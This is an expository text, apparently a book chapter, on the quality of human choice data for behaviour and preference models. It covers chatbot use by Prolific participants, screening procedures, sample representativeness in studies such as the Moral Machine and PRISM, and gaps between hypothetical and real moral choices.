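Published estimates of chatbot use in online studies range from 0% to 35%, according to Sehgal and colleagues, and most come from a single study. Some researchers chose tasks that encourage chatbot use, such as summarising scientific text. The figures also depend on participants' admissions or on software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote an answer.

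Sehgal and colleagues instead compared what people had typed into ChatGPT with their records on Prolific. In an earlier study, 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers later asked them for their Prolific records, and 408 provided usable ones. Together, these 408 had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

In 12,564 submissions (1.76%), the participant sent ChatGPT a message while the submission was open. A language model read these messages to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the participant was meant to provide. It classified 7,100 submissions as assisted, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%).

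Classification errors can't change this result much. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. If 12% of all overlapping submissions had the wrong label and every error went the same way, the true figure would be between 0.8% and 1.2%. Even if ChatGPT had helped with every overlapping submission, the figure would be only 1.76%.

The low rate is compatible with widespread occasional use. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but they averaged 1,747 submissions each. Only 13.5% had used it on at least 2% of their submissions.

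The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the sample, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. Excluding them lowered the rate of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. A study with 100 participants might include none of these people or several, so the average rate is a poor guide to the rate in any one small study.

People seemed to ask for help with particular questions rather than whole studies. In 40% of assisted submissions, they had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the messages typically spanned 29% of the time the study took. People used ChatGPT for something personal, such as an attitude or preference, in about 55% of assisted submissions, and for knowledge or reasoning in 52%, with some submissions involving both.

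Nearly 53% included help with a fixed-format answer, such as a choice, rating or number. Prolific's detector for chatbot text covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss this help. Experiments on gambles and comparisons of two clips collect fixed-format answers.

Participants had little to lose by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. Sixty of the assisted submissions with a payment decision came from studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers paid for all of them. They probably had no way of knowing that these participants had used AI.

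Sehgal and colleagues also asked a separate group of 2,500 Prolific workers about their use of AI. When asked directly, 11% said they had used it to help with a study. Because people may not admit this, the researchers gave most of the group lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Lists that included the statement about AI had a higher average count, and the increase implied that 14% had used it. The difference between 11% and 14% was not statistically significant, so reluctance to admit AI use doesn't seem to explain the low figure. Both figures are far below the 68% in the donated histories, but those histories came only from experienced workers who used ChatGPT regularly.

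The main limit is that the histories cover only one chatbot and one platform. More than three-quarters of the 408 people used another AI service at least monthly, and the histories don't show any help they got from those services. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the rate above the Prolific average. People who agree to share their chat histories may have less to hide, and only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study completed it and donated a history.

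The average also covers every type of study and includes submissions that participants abandoned or that ended after the screening questions. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so a researcher who pays well for an hour of difficult puzzles should expect a rate above 1%. The rate showed no upward trend over the three years, but the records stop in February 2026 and don't cover newer tools.

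Prolific's "100% Human Guarantee" promises a refund of double the cost of a submission if the company's own check for AI agents rates it "low authenticity". The refund is credit for further studies, not cash. The guarantee doesn't cover participants who get help from a chatbot. If the check misses an agent, the researcher gets nothing, even with other evidence that the participant was software. Prolific claims the check was 100% accurate in testing, but the guarantee can't confirm that figure, because the company gives refunds only for agents the check catches.

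### A screening procedure

As with the exclusions in the *Overcooked* study, researchers should settle the whole procedure before they see any data.

1. Choose the checks and write down how many failures lead to removal. Try the checks on people who take the study in person, to find out how often genuine participants fail.
2. Recruit from a panel that keeps a record of each person, and don't advertise which traits qualify.
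3. Run a short paid study first and invite only those who pass to the main one. Because a few people account for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across several studies as well as on single answers.
4. Tell participants whether they may use AI, and explain that the study is about their own choices. Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of workers on one task still used a language model after being asked not to, so the instruction is not enough by itself.
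5. In the main study, include a few trap questions that have nothing to do with the choices being modelled. Randomise the order or side of the options. Record answering times, and use an agent check if the software supports one.
6. Apply the written rule without looking at how removal changes the results. Report how many people each check removed, and give the main result with and without them.
7. Decide on payment separately. Failing one attention check is weak evidence of cheating, so a participant can lose their place in the data without losing their pay.
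8. Keep the excluded answers in a separate file with the reason for each exclusion. Someone who later trains a different model may need a different rule.

A check added after the data arrive can still be useful, as long as the researcher reports it as an unplanned analysis.

### What false answers do to a choice rate

Suppose 1,000 people choose between gambles A and B, 80% of genuine participants prefer A, and false answers split evenly between the two. If 1% of the answers are false, A gets 792 of the 990 genuine answers and 5 of the 10 false ones, so the observed rate is 79.7%. If 10% are false, A gets 720 of the 900 genuine answers and 50 of the 100 false ones, so the observed rate is 77%.

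In general, if a share f of the answers is false, then

observed rate = (1 − f) × p + f × q

where p is the share of genuine answers that go to A and q is the share of false ones that do. The table applies this formula to four true rates.

| True rate for A | 1% false, split evenly | 1% false, all for A | 10% false, split evenly | 10% false, all for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% |
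| 27% | 27.2% | 27.7% | 29.3% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

When 1% of answers are false, they barely matter for most gambles, but when 10% are false, they more than triple the apparent number of people who make a rare choice, such as taking $5 over $10. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the same share of them will be false.

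Random answers also distort the noisy-choice formula, and no single value of b can correct for them. If a tenth of answers are random, the estimate of b is about 11% too low when the true rate is 27%, and a third too low when 98% of people prefer one option. A model with a separate chance of random answers can fit both cases. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues included such a chance, fixed at 10%.

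Random answers shrink the difference between two groups in an experiment. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the 10% loss expected if the assisted answers showed no effect. In another simulation, 4.4% assistance raised an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, which is about what the formula above gives when every false answer goes to the same side of an evenly split question.

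A researcher who randomises the order of two options, A and B, can estimate one part of f directly. If some people always pick whatever comes first, A's share will be higher when A comes first, and the gap between the two orders equals the share of people who do this. A gap of 7 points, for example, would mean about 7% of answers depended on position alone. The gap doesn't count people who click at random or chatbots whose choices don't depend on the order.

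## Who takes part and whom the data represent

Even after researchers remove careless and false answers, a model trained on the remaining participants may predict other people's choices poorly. The participants may differ from the population in age, sex, education or country. If they match it on all of these, they may still choose differently, for example by taking more risks. People in a representative sample also disagree with each other, so researchers have to decide whether one averaged model should represent them all.

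### The same tasks in three samples

In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2018) gave the same paid tasks to three groups. The first was 819 of the 899 undergraduates at Caltech, a highly selective US university. The second was 995 US workers on Mechanical Turk. The third was 1,001 people whom a survey company chose to match the US population in age, income and gender.

| Average result | Matched US sample | Mechanical Turk | Students |
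|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens invested in a risky project, out of 200 | 95 | 98 | 143 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 300 | 115 | 74 | 38 |
| Chose the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma | 46% | 57% | 68% |
| Heads reported from five coin tosses | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers to three trick questions | 0.46 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The risky project returned 2.5 times the investment half the time and nothing otherwise, so investing all 200 tokens gave the highest average winnings. In the coin task, participants earned money for every head they reported. Honest reports would average 2.5 heads, so some people in every group seem to have lied, and the students exaggerated most.

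A behaviour model trained on the students would predict that Americans give a stranger 38 tokens, but the matched sample gave 115. The Mechanical Turk workers were usually closer to the matched sample, but gave about a third less than it did. Snowberg and Yariv suggest using student results as a bound. A researcher could then expect the public to be more generous and more cautious than the students, but would not know by how much.

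Differences in gender and race do not explain these gaps, which remained when Snowberg and Yariv reweighted the students to have the same mix of both as the matched sample. Payment may explain some of the gaps, because a token was worth three times as much to the students.

Experience with studies may also change how people choose. The students had taken previous versions of the survey, and 18 months earlier they had given about as much as the Mechanical Turk workers later did. They may have become less generous through practice or talking to one another. Regular Prolific workers, who may have completed well over a thousand studies, could change in the same way.

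Relations between behaviours were more stable across samples than the levels of those behaviours. Snowberg and Yariv checked 55 correlations among 11 characteristics, such as generosity, risk aversion and being male. In 23 cases, all three samples gave the same result: positive, negative or not significant. Only four cases had a significant positive correlation in one sample and a significant negative one in another. This is encouraging for researchers who want to know which behaviours go together, but the test is lenient, because correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 would count as agreement if both were significant.

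The matched sample also gave the noisiest answers on most tasks. Snowberg and Yariv included two similar versions of some tasks and treated any lack of correlation between the two answers as measurement error. By this measure, error made up 59% of the variation in risky investments in the matched sample, 47% on Mechanical Turk and 43% among the students. For giving, the figures were 37%, 18% and 15%. The method overstates error if people had good reason to answer the two versions differently, but every group saw the same versions.

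Noise makes correlations look weaker. If generosity and risky investment had a true correlation of 0.30, the correlation between single answers to the two tasks would be about 0.21 among the students and 0.15 in the matched sample. A behaviour model also has to predict the noise, so one trained on the students would probably make overconfident predictions about the public.

Differences in which students volunteered for experiments affected the results less than the choice of population. Snowberg and Yariv compared all the students with those who took part in laboratory experiments, counting frequent participants more heavily. The laboratory group gave 26 tokens and invested 132, compared with 38 and 143 among all students. Both differences are much smaller than those between the students and the matched sample.

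### Correcting the mix of participants

Post-stratification reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. For example, if people under 50 are overrepresented in a study of whether people accept a gamble, their answers get less weight.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of population | 55% | 45% |
| Share who accept the gamble | 40% | 20% |
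| Weight of each answer | 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25 |

The uncorrected acceptance rate is 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 20% = 36%. Using the population shares instead gives a corrected rate of 0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 20% = 31%. To train a model on the corrected mix, the researcher multiplies the loss for each answer by that answer's weight.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the 200 older people. The 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 720 from a sample that already had the right mix. The problem grows with each trait the researcher adds. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and five countries make 200 groups, so 1,000 participants would average five per group and some groups would probably be empty.

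Reweighting works badly when a group is nearly absent. If only five of the 1,000 participants were 50 or over, each would have a weight of 90, and the corrected rate would move by 9 percentage points if one of them changed their answer. If no participants were 50 or over, the researcher would have to recruit some or assume that older people choose like younger ones.

Reweighting can also make the estimate worse if a group's volunteers are atypical. Suppose 60% of the older volunteers accept the gamble, compared with 30% of older people in general, perhaps because older people who join online panels are unusually adventurous. The younger volunteers are typical, and 40% of them accept. The true rate is then 35.5%. The uncorrected estimate is 44%, and reweighting raises it to 49% because it gives the atypical older volunteers more influence.

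False claims about group membership cause similar problems. According to the Pew Research Center, bogus respondents in opt-in samples disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In its 2023 comparison of survey answers with known figures, the average error for these groups was nearly twice that for the general population. Pew suggests that bogus respondents may claim to belong to sought-after groups to qualify for surveys, and that their habit of answering yes may inflate the number who say they are Hispanic.

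Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, but only 50 of 1,000 participants claim to belong to it, 20 of them falsely. Genuine participants make some rare choice 2% of the time, while the false ones make it half the time. Without weights, the false participants are 2% of the sample, and the rare choice appears to be made 3.0% of the time. Reweighting the group to 20% raises the false participants' share to 8% and the apparent rate to 5.8%. Researchers should therefore screen participants before reweighting, and separately check the answers from any group with large weights.

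### Two million volunteers

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing illegally, or swerve and kill its three passengers. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and species of the characters.

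People found the website themselves rather than being recruited, and they could share a summary of their answers with friends. About a quarter of them gave usable demographic details. Of these 586,000 people, 27% were women, according to the *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018) published with the article.

Visitors strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, with a standard error of 0.0008.

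That standard error does not account for who visited the website. Awad and colleagues found that no personal characteristic they measured shifted a preference by as much as 0.1. If men and women differed by 0.1, a sample with 27% women would misstate the average of a half-female population by about 0.02. This bias is small compared with 0.49, but nearly 30 times the standard error. Millions more answers from the same kinds of visitors would reduce the standard error further, but not the bias.

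To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with more than 100 participants each and grouped those with similar preferences. The result was three clusters:

- Western, with North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern, with Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and physically fit characters.

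Awad and colleagues report a post-stratification analysis in their supplement as one sign that the data are reliable. They also note that the clusters broadly match an existing map of cultural values and that economic conditions predict some answers. For example, people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare characters of higher status. Awad and colleagues still warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

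The match with cultural and economic measures is better evidence for the differences between countries than for the level of a preference in any one country. Suppose the website attracted mostly young people in every country, and they were more inclined than older people to spare the young. The measured preference for sparing the young would then be too high in every country, but the ranking of countries could still be right.

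### A model that votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a model that could choose for the car. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes would die and whether the victims were passengers. They fitted 23 weights to each visitor's answers, using a formula very similar to the noisy-choice formula. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its numbers.

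Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people. In a new dilemma, the car would use the average weights to score each outcome and choose the highest. They proved that many common voting rules, applied to the preferences this averaged model implies, would accept the same outcome, so the car doesn't have to hold a vote just before a crash.

With two possible outcomes, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore lost little information, but the individual models may still have been inaccurate. Each had 23 weights but was trained on only about 14 comparisons on average, so many different sets of weights could usually fit the same person's answers perfectly.

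Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. They simulated groups of 20 voters with known preferences who chose among five options. When each voter had 10 weights, the learned models picked the group's true winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 weights, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

Each visitor counts equally in the average, so the model reflects the mix of people who visited the website. A country with 448,125 participants has over 4,000 times as much influence as one with 101, whatever their populations. Researchers could reweight the individual models before averaging them, but only for visitors whose characteristics they know.

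### Who rates the language models

Recruitment also affects which language model appears best. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries on Prolific. They chose UK and US samples to match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set a quota for each country so that countries with the most active workers would not dominate. The full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

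Participants held conversations on subjects of their choice, including controversial ones. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank the models overall and within different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Palm 2 ranked four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa.

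Some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, the best of the top ten models often differed from one sample to the next. The subject of conversation also changed the ranking, so regional differences could partly reflect what people asked about.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that suited the US sample badly. A group of 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the whole sample than 100 people drawn from all of it.

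Choices made by a group of 100 White participants suited the whole sample slightly better than those made by a mixed group of 100, but they suited non-White participants less well. The average rating can therefore rise while a minority becomes less satisfied. No single model suited most people, since even the most popular one in the US sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, usually against three others.

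A representative sample of people isn't enough if the replies they choose between all express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that offers religious comfort, and others a secular one. If both replies shown are secular, a person's choice between them can't reveal which kind they prefer.

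Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population on traits including age, gender and education. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three were selected to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression.

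In all five countries, people's average scores centred on the balanced position, with many people towards each end. The researchers also gave the requests in English to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' scores were in a secular and self-expressive region that contained only 41% of the human scores.

Part of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant saw about 14 requests on these two scales, or seven per scale if the requests were evenly divided. If someone chose at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.15. But noise doesn't explain why the language models consistently fell on the same side.

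Researchers usually collect comparisons by generating each answer independently. When Zhang and colleagues did this, on average only 15% of the sets of four answers included one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then trained language models to favour particular values. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers hardly changed the models. When the diverse sets were used, another language model judged the trained model better than the original about 70–90% of the time. The judge had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the experiment shows that the diverse sets made these values easier to learn, but not that people would like the result.

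Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A labelling platform supplied the participants, who earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. These participants are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey. Only 2,215 of the 3,603 belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which are better suited than the whole dataset to research that needs a balanced sample.

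### Modelling people who disagree

A behaviour model can represent disagreement between people without reducing it to one preferred answer. If 70% of people choose answer A over answer B, the model should give A a probability of 70%. A preference model that gives each answer a single score will rank A above B, and a system trained on those scores will tend to give A to everyone.

A model can predict the overall choice rate accurately and still misrepresent individuals. Suppose half of people always accept a gamble and half always refuse it. A model fitted to everyone's pooled choices correctly predicts a 50% acceptance rate. But if it treats each choice as independent, it also predicts that a person who faces the gamble twice will change their answer half the time, when in fact nobody does. This error matters if the model has to simulate the same partner throughout a game.

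**Averaging** needs the least data. A researcher can train a single model on everyone's answers without knowing who gave which, as long as the sample has the right mix of people. Averaging separate models also requires a code that links each answer to the person who gave it.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging weights affects a minority. They assumed that the population has two groups and that everyone within a group has the same weights. The minority then wins less than its share of disputed cases, even when everyone answers truthfully. For a minority of 30%, their formulas give these results:

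| Share of all comparisons on which the groups disagree | Share of disputed comparisons the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

A majority vote on each comparison would be harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute. Choosing one person at random to decide each case would let the minority win 30% of disputes on average, but similar cases could then have different outcomes. Feffer and colleagues also show that people who know how the averaging works can gain by misreporting their preferences. Whenever such misreporting leads to a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

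**Group-level models** need enough people in each group and a label that separates people who disagree. Country alone may be a poor label, since Zhang and colleagues found people towards both ends of the value scales in every country. Chhan and colleagues suggest looking for groups in the answers themselves. This requires an ID for each person and enough questions answered by more than one person. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, whereas in PRISM each prompt came from one participant.

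Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with a few models instead of one. They expect this to improve accuracy, but researchers would then need a way to combine the models quickly when the car has to make a decision.

**Individual-level models** need the most answers per person. The median participant made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. A model needs fewer answers from each person if it starts from what people have in common. Peterson and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a group model of gambling choices for each participant. Noothigattu and colleagues describe later work on the Moral Machine data that assumed everyone's weights came from a common distribution, which improved predictions of people's choices. They also cite a food-donation project in which many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and models of each individual predicted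 about 90% of choices.

A personal assistant could use a model of the person it is helping, starting with a group model for a new user. A driverless car has to make one choice that affects several people, so even with an accurate model of each person, its designers would have to decide how much each person's preferences should count.

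## Whether choices in a study match choices with real consequences

Researchers train behaviour models on choices people make at a computer, usually with little to gain or lose, and then use the models to predict choices people make when driving home or buying insurance. A representative sample doesn't solve this problem, because the same person may choose differently when the stakes are higher, there is less time to think, habit takes over, or they have more information than the study's web page gave them.

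Studies differ in how closely they reproduce the real situation. In a hypothetical choice, such as a Moral Machine dilemma, the participant's answer has no consequences. In an incentivised choice, the answer changes what the participant is paid, usually by a few cents or dollars. In a simulator, participants have to act rather than say what they would do, but a crash injures nobody. Few experiments give people a decision whose consequences would matter to them outside the study, because such experiments are expensive and often unethical.

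### The right pattern or the right values

Researchers who compare driving simulators with real roads use two standards. A simulator has relative validity if a change, such as a new warning sign, changes drivers' behaviour in the same direction as on the road. It has absolute validity if measured values, such as speed, also match those on the road.

*Driving simulator validation for speed research* (Godley, Triggs and Fildes, 2002) compared people driving a real car with people driving a simulator. Rumble strips slowed drivers in both, which supports relative validity. But people generally drove faster in the real car, so the simulator did not have absolute validity for speed.

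Relative validity is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a warning sign works. It may not be enough for a driverless car that has to turn across the path of an oncoming driver. The speeds in this example are invented:

| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed without the sign | 60 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Speed with the sign | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Time to cover 50 metres with the sign | 3.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

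The sign lowers speed by a sixth both in the simulator and on the road, so the simulator gives the engineer the right estimate of the sign's effect. But if the driverless car needs 3.3 seconds to turn and the oncoming driver is 50 metres away, a behaviour model trained in the simulator wrongly predicts that the car has time. It expects the driver to arrive in 3.6 seconds, but on the road the driver arrives in 3.0 seconds, before the car has finished turning.

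A few measurements on real roads could correct this model, because every speed in the example is 20% higher on the road than in the simulator. The correction would fail wherever the ratio is different, such as in heavy rain, so the researcher would need road measurements there too.

### Paid and unpaid answers

Whether payment changes people's answers depends on what the researcher asks. The clearest difference is in willingness to pay, where people say they would spend more than they do. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few studies found very large differences. Another meta-analysis, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), found a smaller gap of about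 21%. Because the gap varies so much between studies, dividing every hypothetical answer by 1.35 would give poor estimates for some products.

Whether participants are actually paid seems to matter much less when they choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023) compared real and hypothetical choices of this kind in the laboratory, in the field and online, and their title states the result: *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*.

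For choices about risk, the difference between real and hypothetical decisions depends on the size of the stakes. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. In the version with larger prizes, the safer gamble paid $40 or $32 and the riskier one $77 or $2. People chose the safer gamble about six times out of ten when the money was real and about five times when it was hypothetical. Raising the prizes further made people more cautious only when the money was real. Participants had already made the same choices for small prizes, and this order may have enlarged the effect.

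A model trained on unpaid gambles may predict small bets well but underestimate how cautious people are with large ones. Small payments don't remove this risk. In choices13k, for example, participants could not lose any money.

### Five mice or one

Researchers can't stage a fatal dilemma to find out what people would do, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice and electric shocks in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students at Ghent University entered a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

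Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% let the timer run out without pressing the button. Of another 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it. The difference is 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 29). A behaviour model trained on the written answers would predict that 66% press the button, but 84% of the students facing the real cages did. The squared error would be 0.032, more than three times the average error of the best model in the choices13k benchmark.

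The two groups differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. The second group was the rest of the student pool and answered right after ten other moral dilemmas. The students who saw the mice had answered those dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, and an experimenter stayed in the room while they decided.

Not all the students fully believed the staged version, either. Afterwards, the students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Still, most felt very uncomfortable, and Bostyn and colleagues got similar results when they left out the most sceptical students.

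### Predicting who will act

Answers to a hypothetical question could give the wrong overall rate of action and still identify which people are more likely to act. Bostyn and colleagues tested this with ten written dilemmas, in which students rated how appropriate it was to harm one person to save several, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a student would choose to press the button by 2.14 in the written mouse dilemma and by 1.35 in the staged one. Only the result for the written mouse dilemma was statistically significant, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour.

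Evans and Brandt (2019) objected to this reasoning because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but noted that the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. The study therefore leaves open whether written answers predict real behaviour less well than they predict other written answers. The criticism does not affect the gap between 16% and 34%, which Evans and Brandt also found in their own analysis.

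Later experiments suggest that hypothetical answers help predict what individuals do, though not very accurately. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. Answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted their decisions, according to the abstract. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own account of the research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

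In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested the link between hypothetical and real choices over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people on Prolific who had answered hypothetical dilemmas four or five years earlier, and asked them to decide which of several other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their earlier answers significantly predicted their new choices. However, about 80% of the sample came from the top and bottom quarters of a personality scale, which can make the link look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample. Losing a dollar is also a much milder harm than an electric shock.

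### Correcting for the difference

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, argues that what psychologists call a response bias could explain the mouse result. The students may have weighed the options in the same way but been more willing to press the button, without switching from one kind of moral reasoning to another.

If that is right, a researcher could correct a model trained on written answers by multiplying its predicted odds by a single number. The odds of pressing were about 1.9 to 1 in the written version (66% against 34%) and 5.25 to 1 in the staged one, so real stakes multiplied them by 2.7. In other dilemmas, the same factor would turn a written rate of 50% into a predicted real rate of 73%, and 20% into 40%.

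One dilemma can't show whether the same factor applies to other dilemmas. A researcher would have to stage at least two, estimate the factor from one and test it on the other. If the prediction failed, the pattern in the written answers would be wrong, as well as the values.

Some uses of hypothetical choices don't need a correction. According to Bostyn and Roets, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang responded to the mouse study by arguing that hypothetical judgements matter even when they don't predict behaviour, partly because people use them to judge others. Hypothetical answers are also reasonable evidence of what the public would accept from a driverless car, which its designers may care about more than what a frightened driver would do.

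### Acting in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets people act out a dilemma that would be too dangerous to stage. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save several people is to push someone to his death. In the second experiment, 63.3% of participants pushed him in virtual reality, while only 10% of those who answered a questionnaire said that pushing was acceptable. In the questionnaire, 10% also said they would push him themselves, so the gap doesn't come from comparing what people would do with what they think is right.

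Other studies found gaps of very different sizes. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviewed 29 papers. In one footbridge experiment, 43% of people pushed in virtual reality and 31% said they would in a text version. When people had only to pull a switch to divert a trolley, 82% did so in virtual reality and 77% said they would in text in one study, compared with 95% and 76% in another. The direction is fairly consistent, with more people sacrificing one to save several when they act than when they say what they would do, but no single correction would fit all of these results.

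The comparison shows that the format changes the answer, but only behaviour with real consequences can show which format is closer to what people would really do. The mouse study gives some support to the virtual-reality figure, because people in it also acted more often than the written answers suggested. But pushing the man in virtual reality has no real consequences either, and participants may do it because they are curious, because the experiment seems to invite it or because they know he is a drawing.

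A simulator can include the difficulty of acting in time, which a questionnaire leaves out. In one driving study in the review, 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could hit either one pedestrian or five, 43% chose to hit the one. When they could hit either five pedestrians or none, only 62.5% avoided the five. Few people would say on a questionnaire that they would rather hit five people than nobody, so a model trained on questionnaires would not predict these failures.

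### The same question on another day

A person's choices in a study may also differ from their later choices because people give different answers to the same question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens. They asked people on Prolific which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

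In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their elderly dependants, their weight and the hours they could work afterwards. The 52 people analysed made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs of patients with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three disputed pairs. Only five people gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

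These figures make people look more consistent than a single repeat of the survey would. Someone who picks patient A 14 times out of 20 counts as 70% stable, but two of their answers drawn at random would differ 44% of the time. Going by the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report, a person's two answers to the same disputed pair would differ about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, 13.7 seconds against 9.1). A confirmation screen let them go back after each choice, and they did so less than 2% of the time, so most of the changes weren't misclicks. People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients similarly, as the noisy-choice formula predicts.

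### Training on one session

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, so running the survey on a different day would have changed the model's prediction for about one pair in five.

Some of this disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to train a precise model. To measure this, the researchers simulated a participant who always follows fixed rules, starting with giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer. Models trained on this participant's answers from different sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. The small amount of data could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between real people's models. The rest suggests that people did change their minds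 between sessions, although their strategies may also be harder to learn than the simulated participant's rules.

Models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. This gap, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprisingly small, would probably have been wider if all the models had been trained on equal amounts of data. They trained each model in the different-person comparison on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, and each model in the same-person comparison on a single session of about 60.

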